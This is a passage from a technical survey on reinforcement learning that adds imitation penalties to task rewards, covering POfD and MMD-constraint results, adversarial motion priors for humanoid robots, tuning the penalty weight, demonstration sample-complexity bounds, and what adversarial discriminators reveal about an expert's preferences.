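| HalfCheetah | Every 15 units of forward movement | 1,828 | 4,463 | 4,771 ± 647 |
| Walker2d | Each unit of forward movement | 1,701 | 6,717 | 7,687 ± 395 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | Keeping the second pole above a set height | 520 | 8,400 | 9,116 ± 1,291 |
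| Humanoid | Each unit of forward movement | 2,800 | 9,575 | 9,823 ± 2,015 |
| Reacher | Touching the ball and holding briefly | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.86 ± 0.34 |

On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the agent's return was 4.5 times that of its only demonstration, so the penalty didn't confine it to the demonstrator's level. The evidence that POfD beats dense-reward training is weaker, because Walker2d is the only task where its lead exceeds the spread reported with the score.

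The other methods in the comparison cover the two ends of the range of λ. Reinforcement learning on the sparse reward alone (λ = 0) failed on almost every task, though on HalfCheetah it improved, but only after about 400 iterations. Ho and Ermon's pure imitation, the limit of a very large λ, solved Cart Pole but only matched the imperfect demonstration on Mountain Car and fell short of it on Humanoid. Combining the two rewards was therefore essential in these experiments, although Kang and colleagues' main results don't show how performance varies between the two ends.

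Kang and colleagues also compared POfD with methods that add the demonstration to the agent's stored experience. These methods did poorly too. The researchers argue that this is because the methods implicitly penalise differences in occupancy, with each state-action pair weighted by the square of its reward. If so, most of the demonstration gets no weight in a task where most steps have zero reward.

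### POfD in another group's experiments

POfD did far worse when Jing and colleagues tested it on six tasks, again with one imperfect demonstration and sparse rewards. They compared it with a fixed-weight MMD penalty, an MMD penalty with a decaying weight, and behavioural cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on the original dense rewards.

| Task | Demonstration | POfD | Fixed MMD penalty | Decaying MMD penalty | Cloning first | Constraint |
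|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 81 | 45 | −120 | 79 | 83 | 83 |
| Double Pendulum | 1,488 | 628 | 1,903 | 1,672 | 8,929 | 9,331 |
| Hopper | 970 | 32 | 1,225 | 1,220 | 1,356 | 2,330 |
| Walker2d | 1,844 | −1 | 286 | 282 | 2,607 | 3,484 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,110 | 2,802 | 1,518 | 2,593 | 3,832 | 4,107 |
| Ant | 1,942 | −69 | −3,711 | −117 | −5,377 | 2,646 |

A Walker2d score of −1 and a score of 7,687 can't both be typical of POfD with one mediocre demonstration. Demonstration quality doesn't explain the gap, since Jing and colleagues' demonstration had a slightly higher return than Kang and colleagues', but the experiments differed in other ways. Kang and colleagues trained their demonstrators and reference agents with TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, while Jing and colleagues used PPO, a later one. The sparse rewards were similar but not identical. Jing and colleagues also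 used their own settings for POfD and stopped every method after a fixed amount of experience, which puts slow learners at a disadvantage.

Those settings deserve some suspicion. In the workshop experiments, Jing and colleagues gave POfD's discriminator term a weight of 0.1 on most tasks and 0.01 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and switched off POfD's entropy bonus. For their own method, the starting tolerance ranged from 0.00001 on Ant to 0.01 on Walker2d. They therefore still had to choose a number for each task when using the constraint, and they appear to have tuned their own method more finely than POfD.

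POfD's scores also varied across the group's own experiments. On Double Pendulum, with a demonstration of the same return, it scored 4,191 in the workshop experiments and 628 in the later paper. The workshop figure comes from the best of five training runs, which may account for much of the difference, but the difference also suggests that POfD was unstable in the group's experiments.

The comparison among the MMD methods is more informative because they all measure divergence the same way. Letting the weight decay greatly improved the scores on Mountain Car, HalfCheetah and Ant but helped little or not at all on the other three tasks. The constraint did better than either penalty on all six. Part of its advantage could come from its early updates, which often imitate the expert without using the task reward. Cloning first, which also begins with imitation, beat both MMD penalties on every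 task but Ant. But imitation with MMD alone scored only 9 on Walker2d, so early imitation can't fully explain the constraint's advantage.

These results support trying a constraint or an initial phase of imitation when a fixed penalty performs badly, but they don't show whether a constraint would have outperformed POfD itself with equal tuning.

### Task and style rewards in humanoid control

The most active practical use of a task reward plus an imitation reward is teaching simulated characters and humanoid robots to move naturally. In the adversarial motion prior (AMP) method, Peng and colleagues add an imitation reward, called the style reward, to the task reward with a weight w_S.

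AMP's discriminator doesn't output a probability. It learns to give transitions from the clips a score of 1 and the character's own transitions a score of −1, with a squared error for missing either target. For a score z, the style reward is

r_S = max(0, 1 − ¼(z − 1)²).

AMP's style reward lies between 0 and 1, so the style term adds at most w_S per step. This makes the weights easier to interpret than with −log(1 − D), which has no upper limit. If the character matches the clips perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0 everywhere and the reward is 0.75. But because the reward is never negative, it also encourages the character to stay in the episode. AMP ends most episodes when anything other than the character's feet touches the ground, so part of the style reward is in effect a reward for not falling.

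Peng and colleagues handle imperfect demonstrations differently, by restricting the discriminator's inputs. The inputs are the pelvis's velocity, the joints' rotations and velocities, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. They include nothing about the task, such as the location of a target. A character can therefore go somewhere no actor went without a direct penalty, provided it moves similarly to the actors. For the docking robot, this would mean comparing its speed and turning rate with the driver's but leaving out its position in the room. The robot could then take the shortcut without penalty unless it required unusual driving.

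Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, changed these inputs to make a humanoid robot harder to knock over. Their discriminator compares features such as the motion of the centre of mass and the forces at the feet, and its reference data come from trajectory optimisation instead of human motion. At an 80 per cent success rate, the robot withstood a push 16.7 per cent stronger than it did with AMP, and it recovered in 47.9 per cent less time. Because the source of the reference data also changed, the gain may not come from the features alone.

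Walking clips are also poor demonstrations for a robot that has fallen over. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) trains one discriminator on getting up and another on walking and running, and switches between them according to the robot's state. The switch changes which behaviour earns the style reward, but not the reward's weight, λ_amp.

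Most of these systems still rely on weights that a designer sets by hand. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* uses a 0.9 to 0.1 split to keep command following as the primary objective. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) lets the coefficients of its task rewards change over a curriculum, and *DAMP* describes a "dynamic reward interpolation mechanism" for balancing task and style. According to *T-GMP* (2026), adding a style reward made its policy much less sensitive to the weights in general, because the clips already specify much of what a designer would otherwise need separate reward terms to express.

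*Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (2025) reverses Jing and colleagues' constraint. Its method, ConsMimic, maximises the style reward while requiring the task return to stay above a fraction α of the best achievable return. The weight on the task increases when the return is below this threshold and decreases when the threshold is met, so that training then concentrates on style. In the one-step example, α = 0.9 would give a policy that takes the better action 90 per cent of the time, which is as close to the expert as the threshold allows.

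This arrangement suits a designer who knows how much performance to sacrifice for style but not how much divergence to allow. But the best achievable return is usually unknown, so ConsMimic updates its estimate during training. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the best return also requires positive returns. If the best return were −100, 90 per cent of it would be −90, which no policy could reach.

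### Reading a sweep over the weight

A designer who is unsure of λ usually trains agents at several values and compares them. Each value should be a constant multiple of the one before, for example 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, because the effect depends on the ratio of the reward to λ. In the one-step example, the probability of the better action rises by only 0.18 when λ falls from 10 to 1, but by 0.60 when λ falls from 1 to 0.1. The comparison should also include λ = 0 and pure imitation. If the best value is at one end of the range tested, the range was too narrow.

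The designer should plot the task return and the divergence separately. The combined score J − λD is of no use for comparing runs, since its definition changes with λ. If training always found the best policy, a higher weight could never increase the task return. To see this, let J₁ and D₁ be the return and divergence of the best policy at λ₁, and J₂ and D₂ those at a larger weight λ₂. Each policy is best at its own weight, so

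J₁ − λ₁D₁ ≥ J₂ − λ₁D₂ and J₂ − λ₂D₂ ≥ J₁ − λ₂D₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0, so D₂ ≤ D₁. The first inequality then implies J₂ ≤ J₁.

If the measured return rises with λ, then unless the rise is noise, training at the lower weight failed to find the best policy. This is expected in sparse-reward tasks, where the return typically climbs from nearly zero as the penalty starts to help with exploration, then falls as the penalty starts to hold the agent to the expert's level. The best λ in such a sweep is a compromise between these two effects. The designer can test whether the penalty is holding the agent back by continuing the best run with a smaller weight. If the return climbs further, it was, and a decaying weight or a constraint is likely to help.

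Jing and colleagues ran a similar sweep over their tolerance, d, on HalfCheetah, keeping it fixed within each run. The agent scored −587 at d = 1, −54 at 0.1, 2,948 at 0.001 and −11 at 0.000001. The loose settings gave too little guidance, and the tightest kept the agent too close to a poor demonstration.

They then let the tolerance grow from 0.001 and concluded that this worked better overall than keeping it fixed. The scores were 3,471 with ε = 0.000001, 3,287 with ε = 0.001, and 2,943 with ε = 0.002. But at ε = 0.000001 the tolerance grows by only 1 per cent in 10,000 updates, which is practically the same as a fixed tolerance, and the fixed tolerance scored 2,948. This 523-point gap is almost certainly noise, and it is larger than the other differences they attributed to letting the tolerance grow.

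Picking the highest score from a sweep also favors lucky runs. A designer can correct for this by choosing λ on one set of random seeds and reporting the return from new ones.

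## How errors from few demonstrations affect training

Training relies on an estimate of the true divergence between agent and expert. Four kinds of error can affect the result, and more recordings of the expert help with only some of them. The recordings may be too few to show everything the expert does. The discriminator may be so strong that it memorises the recordings, or so weak that it misses differences that matter. Policy training may stop before the agent has found the best match. The recordings may also come from conditions that differ from the agent's own.

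### Behaviour missing from the recordings

Suppose the driver takes the robot behind the sofa in 5 per cent of runs. The chance that none of 20 recordings shows this route is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. With a single recording the chance is 0.95, and the designer needs 59 recordings to bring it below 0.05.

If the branch behind the sofa is missing from the recordings, exact matching teaches the agent to avoid it, as Ho and Ermon warn. An agent that copies the driver perfectly goes behind the sofa in 5 per cent of its runs. If we treat the route as a single choice, this agent's JS divergence from the recordings is 0.018, while an agent that never goes behind the sofa has a divergence of zero. The penalty is therefore higher for the perfect imitator, and under reverse KL it is infinite.

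The consequences depend on why the driver took the branch. If the driver simply preferred it, the agent only fails to learn that preference. But if the driver took it because the usual route was blocked, the agent will sometimes find the route blocked too, and the recordings don't show what to do next. A discriminator that outputs nearly 0 for every action there gives the agent the same demonstration reward whatever it does.

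Rarer branches are more likely to be missing from the recordings, but the agent also needs them less often. A branch that occurs with probability p has probability p(1 − p)ᴺ of being absent from N recordings and then coming up in a new run. This is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 recordings, so the 5 per cent branch is close to the worst case, at 1.8 per cent. A 1 per cent branch is more likely to be missing, with probability 0.82, but the chance that it is missing and then comes up is only 0.8 per cent. Summed over |S| states, the chance that a new run enters a state missing from the recordings is at most of order |S|/N.

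### Why runs count for more than pairs

Twenty recordings of 200 steps contain 4,000 state-action pairs but only 20 draws of the route, because the driver chooses the route once per run and the rest of the run follows from that choice. The chance of missing a behaviour that occurs 5 per cent of the time would be about 10⁻⁸⁹ only if the 4,000 pairs were independent draws.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, make the general point that the standard bound on a cloned policy's average error doesn't improve with longer recordings, even though they contain more information. The pairs within a recording depend on each other, so the bound doesn't improve even if there are only two candidate policies.

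Longer recordings help with behaviour that recurs within a run, such as steering around chair legs. If the correlation between pairs from the same recording is c, the 4,000 pairs give about as much information for estimating an average as 4,000/(1 + 199c) independent pairs. That is 191 at c = 0.1 and 20 at c = 1. A designer with an hour of the driver's time will usually learn more from many short runs with different starting points than from a few long ones.

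The same dependence affects testing. If the designer sets aside random pairs to check the discriminator, the training data will still contain nearly identical neighbours of those pairs, and the discriminator will appear more accurate than it is. Setting aside whole recordings avoids this.

### A discriminator that is too strong or too weak

Even if the agent imitates the driver perfectly, it almost never lands exactly on a recorded point, because the recordings are finite and the robot's positions and headings are continuous. A discriminator of unlimited flexibility can memorise the recorded points and always tell them from the agent's runs. The estimated JS divergence is then log 2 and the reward −log(1 − D) is zero everywhere, just as when the agent never visits the expert's states.

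*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that the JS divergence between a Gaussian distribution and any finite sample from it is log 2. The Wasserstein distance takes into account how close points are, but it doesn't solve the problem in high dimensions. For a Gaussian whose points typically lie at a distance of 1 from the centre, the Wasserstein distance to its own sample is at least 1.1, unless the sample grows faster than any polynomial in the number of dimensions, because the nearest sampled point is too far away. The estimated distance can also be too low, since it would be near zero for an agent that only replayed the recorded points.

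Restricting the discriminator makes the estimate more reliable. In a simple case, the discriminator may only use K yes-or-no tests, such as "did the robot come within half a metre of a wall?", with one answer per run. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95 per cent confidence all K recorded frequencies lie within

ε = √(log(40K)/(2N))

of the driver's true frequencies. To reach ε = 0.1 takes 185 recordings for a single test and 530 for a thousand tests, so a much richer set of tests costs less than three times as much data. With 20 recordings, however, ε is 0.30 for one test and 0.51 for a thousand. Twenty recordings support only crude comparisons.

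Arora and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks. For a network with p parameters, a sample of order p log(p/ε)/ε² is enough to measure the distance to within ε of its true value, up to factors that depend on the range of the network's outputs and how sharply they can change. The distance here is the largest difference that a network of this size can detect, not the JS divergence.

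Restricting the discriminator also limits the differences it can detect. Arora and colleagues show that a restricted network can't distinguish the true distribution from one made up of roughly p/ε² distinct examples, and that giving it more real examples doesn't help. An agent with a limited range of behaviour could therefore pass the discriminator's test. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* points out the extreme case, in which the discriminator always outputs the same number and the measured distance is zero for every agent. Ho and Ermon describe the same weakness in older methods that scored behaviour by weighted sums of hand-chosen features. If no such sum explains the expert's behaviour, an agent can score as well as the expert on every sum and still act differently.

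*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* shows both sides of the trade-off in experiments with a gradient penalty, which discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output. At γ = 0.999, penalty coefficients of 0.1 and 1 produced better agents than 0 or 10. In theory, removing layers should also help, but it made no significant difference.

### Unfinished training and changed conditions

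An agent can also fail to match the expert because it hasn't had enough practice. More recordings won't fix this. Moulin and colleagues give an idea of how much practice a guarantee may require. They study environments in which transitions and rewards are linear in d known features. Their method comes within ε of the best return after a number of steps of order

(H³d³ + H^{7/2} d log|A|)/ε²,

where H = 1/(1 − γ) and |A| is the number of actions. With γ = 0.99, ten features, four actions and ε = 1, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100, this is about a billion steps, ignoring constants. It is an upper bound, and practical methods often need far fewer. The analysis also allows the reward to change between episodes in the worst possible way. This matters for imitation, where the reward changes whenever the discriminator does.

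Differences in recording conditions can be harder to spot. In the two-state world, suppose the expert made its recordings on a dry floor, but the agent's floor is slippery, so 5 per cent of its attempts to stay in A fail and end in B. An agent with exactly the expert's policy then has a weight of 0.69 on staying in A, compared with the expert's 1, so the total variation is 0.31. No policy can lower it, and more recordings from the dry floor would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong target.

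The penalty may push the agent towards worse actions. A heavier robot needs stronger motor commands to follow the driver's path, but a state-action penalty pushes it towards the driver's weaker ones. A penalty that compares only states avoids this problem. If the recordings came from a different camera, the discriminator may separate the two sets of images by brightness rather than by how the robot drives. The reward is then as uninformative as one from a discriminator that has memorised the data.

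Some simple tests can help tell these problems apart.

| Problem | Likely sign | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Too few recordings | Results change a lot when the designer leaves one recording out | More runs, from varied starting points |
| Discriminator too strong | High output on its training recordings, low on recordings set aside | Gradient penalty or fewer inputs |
| Discriminator too weak | Output near ½ although the behaviour visibly differs | A larger network or better inputs |
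| Unfinished policy training | Reward keeps rising when training continues with the discriminator fixed | More experience for the agent |
| Different sensors or starting points | High output on recordings set aside, low on the agent's very first states | New recordings, or removal of the inputs that differ |
| Different dynamics | Recorded actions, replayed from the recorded start, lead somewhere else | New recordings, or comparison of states alone |

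With a single demonstration, the designer has no recording to set aside and can't run several of these tests.

### From divergence to lost return

The occupancy divergence limits how much return an imitator can lose. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Since the return is a weighted sum of occupancies,

J(π_E) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)) r(s,a).

The loss is largest if the reward is 1 wherever the expert's occupancy is higher and 0 wherever the agent's is. The sum then adds up the expert's excess over the agent, which is the total variation, so

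J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ TV(ρ_π, ρ_E)/(1 − γ).

The agent in the two-state world that leaves A with probability 0.1 per step attains this bound. If staying in A gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the expert's return is 10 and the agent's is 4.74. The loss of 5.26 equals the total variation, 0.526, divided by 1 − 0.9. If leaving A also gave a reward of 1, the loss would be 4.74, below the bound.

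*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound on the loss in terms of the JS divergence, √(2·JS)/(1 − γ). In the example it equals 6.8, so it is somewhat looser than the total variation bound. At γ = 0.99, where the highest possible return is 100, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires a total variation of at most 0.01, or a JS divergence of at most 0.00005 if the JS bound is used. Twenty recordings can leave an error of 0.30 in a single frequency, so they are far too few to guarantee such a close match.

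For cloning, the same paper bounds the loss by

√(KL/2) × (1/(1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ)²),

where KL is the average divergence between the policies in the expert's states. The bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), the *effective horizon*, and in the two-state world it comes to 23, although the agent can't lose more than 10. The occupancy bound grows only linearly, which seems to favour occupancy matching.

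But the two bounds depend on different quantities. The occupancy bound is linear in the occupancy divergence, which already includes the effect of compounding errors and so is harder to make small. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* notes that the agent has to interact with the environment to reduce this divergence. The linear bound therefore doesn't show that occupancy matching needs fewer demonstrations.

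### How many recordings cloning and matching need

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* bounds the errors of cloning and adversarial imitation in terms of m, the number of recorded pairs. The bound for cloning is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)²m) if the expert is deterministic and the set of candidate policies includes it. For adversarial imitation, the sampling part of the bound is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)√m), which grows more slowly with the horizon but also shrinks more slowly as m increases. Ignoring constants, cloning has the smaller bound once m exceeds 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 pairs at γ = 0.99.

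The adversarial bound also assumes that the pairs are independent, which pairs from the same recording are not, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of functions the discriminator can represent. For discriminator outputs between −1 and 1, the sampling error also includes a term of 12√(log(2/δ)/m), where m is the number of pairs and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 4,000 independent pairs and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.36, which could mean a loss of 36 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, before the other terms are added.

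The accompanying experiments fit the general pattern. With three recordings for each of three simulated movement tasks, cloning fell behind adversarial imitation as the effective horizon grew. Cloning was competitive when there were many recordings.

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) study how well any method could do, assuming a finite number of states |S|, episodes of H steps, and N independent recordings. The last column of the table shows how many recordings would keep the loss below 10 out of 200, for 100 states and 200 steps, ignoring constants.

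| What the learner has | Loss for a deterministic expert, at worst | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | of order \|S\|H²/N | 400,000 |
| N episodes in which it can ask the expert what to do | of order \|S\|H²/N | 400,000 |
| Recordings and exact knowledge of the transitions | at most of order min(\|S\|H^{3/2}/N, H√(\|S\|/N)) | 28,000 |

Cloning achieves the rate in the first row, and no method can improve on it in the worst case. The H² arises because the learner has to guess in states that the recordings missed, and in the hardest environments one wrong guess ruins the rest of the episode. More surprisingly, the second row shows that even asking the expert questions during training doesn't help in the worst case.

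Knowing the transitions does help. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues propose a method that copies the expert in every recorded state and chooses actions in other states to match the expert's distribution. The penalised agent is between knowing the transitions and not knowing them, since it starts without that knowledge but can learn about them by running. Even with known transitions, no method can guarantee a loss below the order of |S|H/N, so the example would still require about 2,000 recordings.

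Foster and colleagues challenge the idea that the usual form of cloning, based on log-probabilities, is at a disadvantage over long horizons. Their main idea is easiest to see when the expert is deterministic and its policy belongs to a finite list Π of candidates.

Let q be the probability that a candidate policy, choosing actions in the states of an expert run, differs from the expert at least once. Until it does, it produces the same run as the expert. If total rewards lie between 0 and R, its average loss is therefore at most Rq. But q also determines how easily the recordings rule the policy out. On average, the candidate gives a probability of 1 − q to all the actions in one recording, and (1 − q)ⁿ to those in n recordings. The expert's own policy gives them a probability of 1. Cloning can choose the candidate only if it also gives them a probability of 1, which happens with probability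 at most (1 − q)ⁿ. Allowing for all the policies on the list, with probability 1 − δ,

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ R log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The length of the run appears only through R. A small error has more chances to do damage in a longer run, but each recording is also more likely to reveal it. Foster and colleagues use a more general argument that also covers experts who act at random, but it gives a larger constant.

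If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the loss grows linearly with the horizon. This is consistent with the H² result, because Rajaraman and colleagues let the expert follow a different rule at every time step. The learner must then learn H separate rules. When one rule applies throughout, as with most neural-network policies, each recorded step provides evidence about all the others.

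In this setting, Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can beat a loss of order H/n on every problem, even if it knows the transitions and can query the expert. Occupancy matching therefore has no general advantage over cloning here, although it may in particular environments. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the researchers rescaled the rewards to remove the effect of episode length and found that the loss of cloned policies did not grow with the horizon.

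An expert who sometimes acts at random is harder to imitate. The loss falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and when there is a reward at every step, the number of recordings needed can grow as H² for any imitation method. Human drivers are rarely perfectly consistent, so this case may be more relevant.

The results also assume that the candidate policies include the expert's. A network that only approximates the driver's commands makes a small error at every step, and Foster and colleagues acknowledge that this could change the comparison. The errors may partly explain why cloning did so badly on Ho and Ermon's humanoid. With a thousand candidate policies and 95 per cent confidence, even the favourable bound only limits the loss to about half of R for 20 recordings, and it gives no guarantee for a single recording.

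### When other agents can respond

The return bound assumes the environment stays the same. If the environment contains other agents who can change their behaviour, an imitator can match the expert exactly and still be easy to exploit. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study games in which the experts have reached a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by changing its policy alone. They measure how much a player could gain by deviating from the imitators' policies. Even when the occupancy measures match exactly, this gain can be of order 1/(1 − γ), as large as the return.

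The problem again comes from states missing from the demonstrations. Suppose two robots always keep right when they meet in a corridor, so the recordings never show what either would do if the other cut across. If the copy of one robot happens to stop and wait, the other can gain by cutting across every time. When the experts visit every state, exactly matching their state-action pairs removes the problem, but matching only their states doesn't. Bergerault and colleagues give a three-state cooperative game in which the imitators visit each state as often as the experts but earn an average of −1 per step instead of ⅔.

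If each expert's policy is best whatever the others do, cloning guarantees that the possible gain from deviating is at most proportional to the cloning error times the number of players, divided by (1 − γ)².

### Guarantees with a task reward

The return bound holds for any two policies, so it still applies when a task reward is added, and it then also limits how far the agent can outperform the expert. The sample-complexity results no longer apply, because they are for agents that match the recordings as closely as they can. A penalised agent departs from the recordings wherever the extra task reward outweighs the penalty.

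The penalised objective provides a guarantee of its own. Let D̂(π) be the estimated divergence of policy π from the recordings, and let η be the amount by which the trained policy π̂ falls short of the highest possible value of J − λD̂. Then for any other policy π,

J(π̂) − λD̂(π̂) ≥ J(π) − λD̂(π) − η.

Because D̂ is never negative, it follows that

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − λD̂(π) − η.

If the estimate is perfect, D̂(π_E) is zero for the expert's policy π_E, so a fully trained agent does at least as well as the expert whatever the penalty weight λ. Estimating from few demonstrations usually makes D̂(π_E) positive, and the agent may then do worse than the expert by up to λ times this error. Restricting the discriminator helps keep the error small.

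The JS divergence never exceeds log 2. When π is the best possible policy, the inequality therefore limits the loss to 0.69λ + η, even if the discriminator has memorised the recordings or the recordings come from the wrong floor. At λ = 0.1, a fully trained docking robot would be within 0.07 of the best possible return. Reverse KL has no upper limit, so if the recordings miss something the expert does, D̂(π_E) is infinite and the inequality no longer limits the loss.

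The weak point is η, which can be almost as large as the entire return if the robot never finds its dock. This may happen when the task reward is sparse and the discriminator has memorised the recordings. A small penalty weight limits the harm from misleading recordings but doesn't supply the guidance that good ones would have given.

The same estimation error can also affect a constraint on the divergence. If D̂(π_E) exceeds the tolerance, even the expert would violate the constraint. Jing and colleagues' algorithm could then keep imitating the recordings, without using the task reward, until the tolerance had grown large enough.

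The task reward can make up for the missing evidence about the branch behind the sofa. Using the branch in 5 per cent of runs raises the JS divergence from the recordings by 0.018. At λ = 0.5 this adds 0.009 to the penalty, so the agent will use the branch if doing so raises its average return by more than 0.009. But if the driver went behind the sofa to avoid a sleeping dog, and the task reward does not account for dogs, the task reward gives the agent no incentive to do the same.

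## What the result says about the expert's preferences

Suppose the driver goes left at the sofa nine times out of ten, and the trained agent does too. Matching the driver's behaviour doesn't show why the driver goes left. The route on the left may be shorter, the driver may be avoiding the dog, or the remote control may pull to one side. The reason matters only if the room changes, for example if someone moves the sofa. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare this problem to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that patterns in people's decisions change when the circumstances behind them change.

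Training with an occupancy penalty produces a policy and a discriminator. The policy shows roughly how often the expert does each thing. The discriminator's output supplies a reward during training, but it is usually a mistake to treat it as an estimate of what the expert wants.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as the dual of matching

Ho and Ermon prove a close relation between occupancy matching and inverse reinforcement learning, the search for a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. They start from a matching problem:

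maximise H(ρ) subject to ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every pair.

H is the *causal entropy*, which measures how random the agent's choices of action are. Only the expert's own occupancy measure satisfies all the constraints, so the solution is obvious. The useful part is the multipliers. Attach a multiplier c(s,a) to each constraint and look for a saddle point of

Σ c(s,a) (ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) − H(ρ),

which is a minimum over ρ and a maximum over c. With c fixed, minimising over ρ is ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, where c is a cost (a negative reward). Maximising over c is inverse reinforcement learning, because it looks for costs under which the expert does well compared with every other policy. Inverse reinforcement learning is therefore the *dual* of occupancy matching, and the cost it recovers is the set of optimal multipliers. The problem is convex, so an agent trained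 on the recovered cost, with the entropy bonus, ends up with the expert's occupancy measure.

Older algorithms worked on the dual directly. In each round, they ran reinforcement learning to completion on the current costs, then raised the cost of whatever the agent did more often than the expert and lowered the cost of whatever it did less often. To avoid a complete run every round, Ho and Ermon's method alternates small updates to the agent and the costs.

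A multiplier measures how fast the objective would improve if the constraint were loosened slightly. At the sofa, shifting probability from left to right makes the agent more random, and at the driver's 90 to 10 split the entropy rises at a rate of log 9, or about 2.20, per unit of probability shifted. If the reward for turning right is 2.20 lower than for turning left, an agent with the entropy bonus goes left 90 per cent of the time. The 2.20 difference equals the driver's own preference only if the driver also trades reward against randomness in this way.

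Ho and Ermon also add a penalty ψ(c) on the costs, which relaxes the exact matching. Inverse reinforcement learning with this penalty, followed by reinforcement learning, minimises ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π), where ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. Choosing a divergence therefore also means choosing which cost functions to favour as explanations of the expert.

### What a trained discriminator records

If the agent matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every state-action pair. The demonstration reward −log(1 − D) is then 0.693 everywhere, so a new agent would receive as much reward for hitting a wall as for docking. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives the discriminator's constant output as the reason Ho and Ermon's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020)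 also points out that the final reward from adversarial imitation can't train a new policy from scratch.

This is consistent with the duality result, because the demonstration rewards come from the entropy term. If the entropy bonus has weight τ, the demonstration rewards of two actions at the optimum differ by τ times the log-ratio of their probabilities. Ho and Ermon used τ = 0.001 on one task and zero on the others. With a weight of 0.001, the rewards for left and right at the sofa would differ by only 0.0022, which is far too small to detect in a noisy classifier.

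Adding a task reward usually keeps the agent from matching the expert, so the discriminator's output is no longer flat, but it then reflects where the agent and the expert still differ. Suppose going left earns a task reward of 1, going right earns 0, and the expert driver goes left 80 per cent of the time. With a reverse-KL penalty and λ = 1, the agent's best policy goes left 91.6 per cent of the time.

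| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Agent | 0.916 | 0.084 |
| Discriminator output | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Demonstration reward, log D − log(1 − D) | −0.14 | 0.86 |

The driver prefers left by four to one, but the demonstration reward is higher for right because the agent goes right too rarely. A designer who interpreted this reward as the driver's preference would wrongly conclude that the driver prefers right.

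The demonstration reward is exactly 1 higher for going right, which cancels the task reward for going left. They cancel because, at the best trade-off, the agent can't gain by shifting probability between two actions it uses, so the weighted demonstration reward has to offset any difference in task reward. In longer tasks, the same balance applies to total future reward. A fully trained discriminator therefore mostly reflects the task reward with its sign reversed, and the designer already knew the task reward.

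Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, keeps the information about the expert by building the agent's known action probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

At a perfect match D is still ½, but this now requires exp(f) to equal the expert's action probability. The network f therefore equals log π_E(a|s) even after D has become constant. At the sofa, f is −0.105 for left and −2.303 for right, and the difference is again 2.20.

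However, log π_E only restates the expert's policy and doesn't explain the preferences behind it. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that log π_E is always a valid solution if the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of weight 1. Training on this reward amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the agent's and the expert's policies in the states the agent visits.

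### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) stress that several rewards can fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited. In the extreme case, where the expert only maximises return, a constant reward explains any expert because it makes every policy equally good. Assuming that the expert also gets an entropy bonus rules out the constant reward, but other ambiguities remain.

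If an expert chooses with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), doubling both r and τ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A gap of 2.20 could therefore mean a weak preference in a careful driver or a strong one in a careless driver. Because the recordings don't determine the scale of the recovered reward relative to the task reward, a designer who wants to add the two still has to choose a weight.

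The recordings contain no information about the reward in any part of the room the driver can't reach. If the driver could go somewhere but never does, they show at most that going there isn't attractive enough.

**Potential shaping.** Take any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. When the discounted rewards of a run are added up, each state's Φ enters once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure. Only −Φ of the starting state survives. This amount is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

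Cao and colleagues describe every reward that leads to a given policy when the expert has an entropy bonus of known weight τ. For any function v of the state, the reward

r(s,a) = τ log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

makes π_E the best policy, with v as its value function, and there are no others. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), since the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

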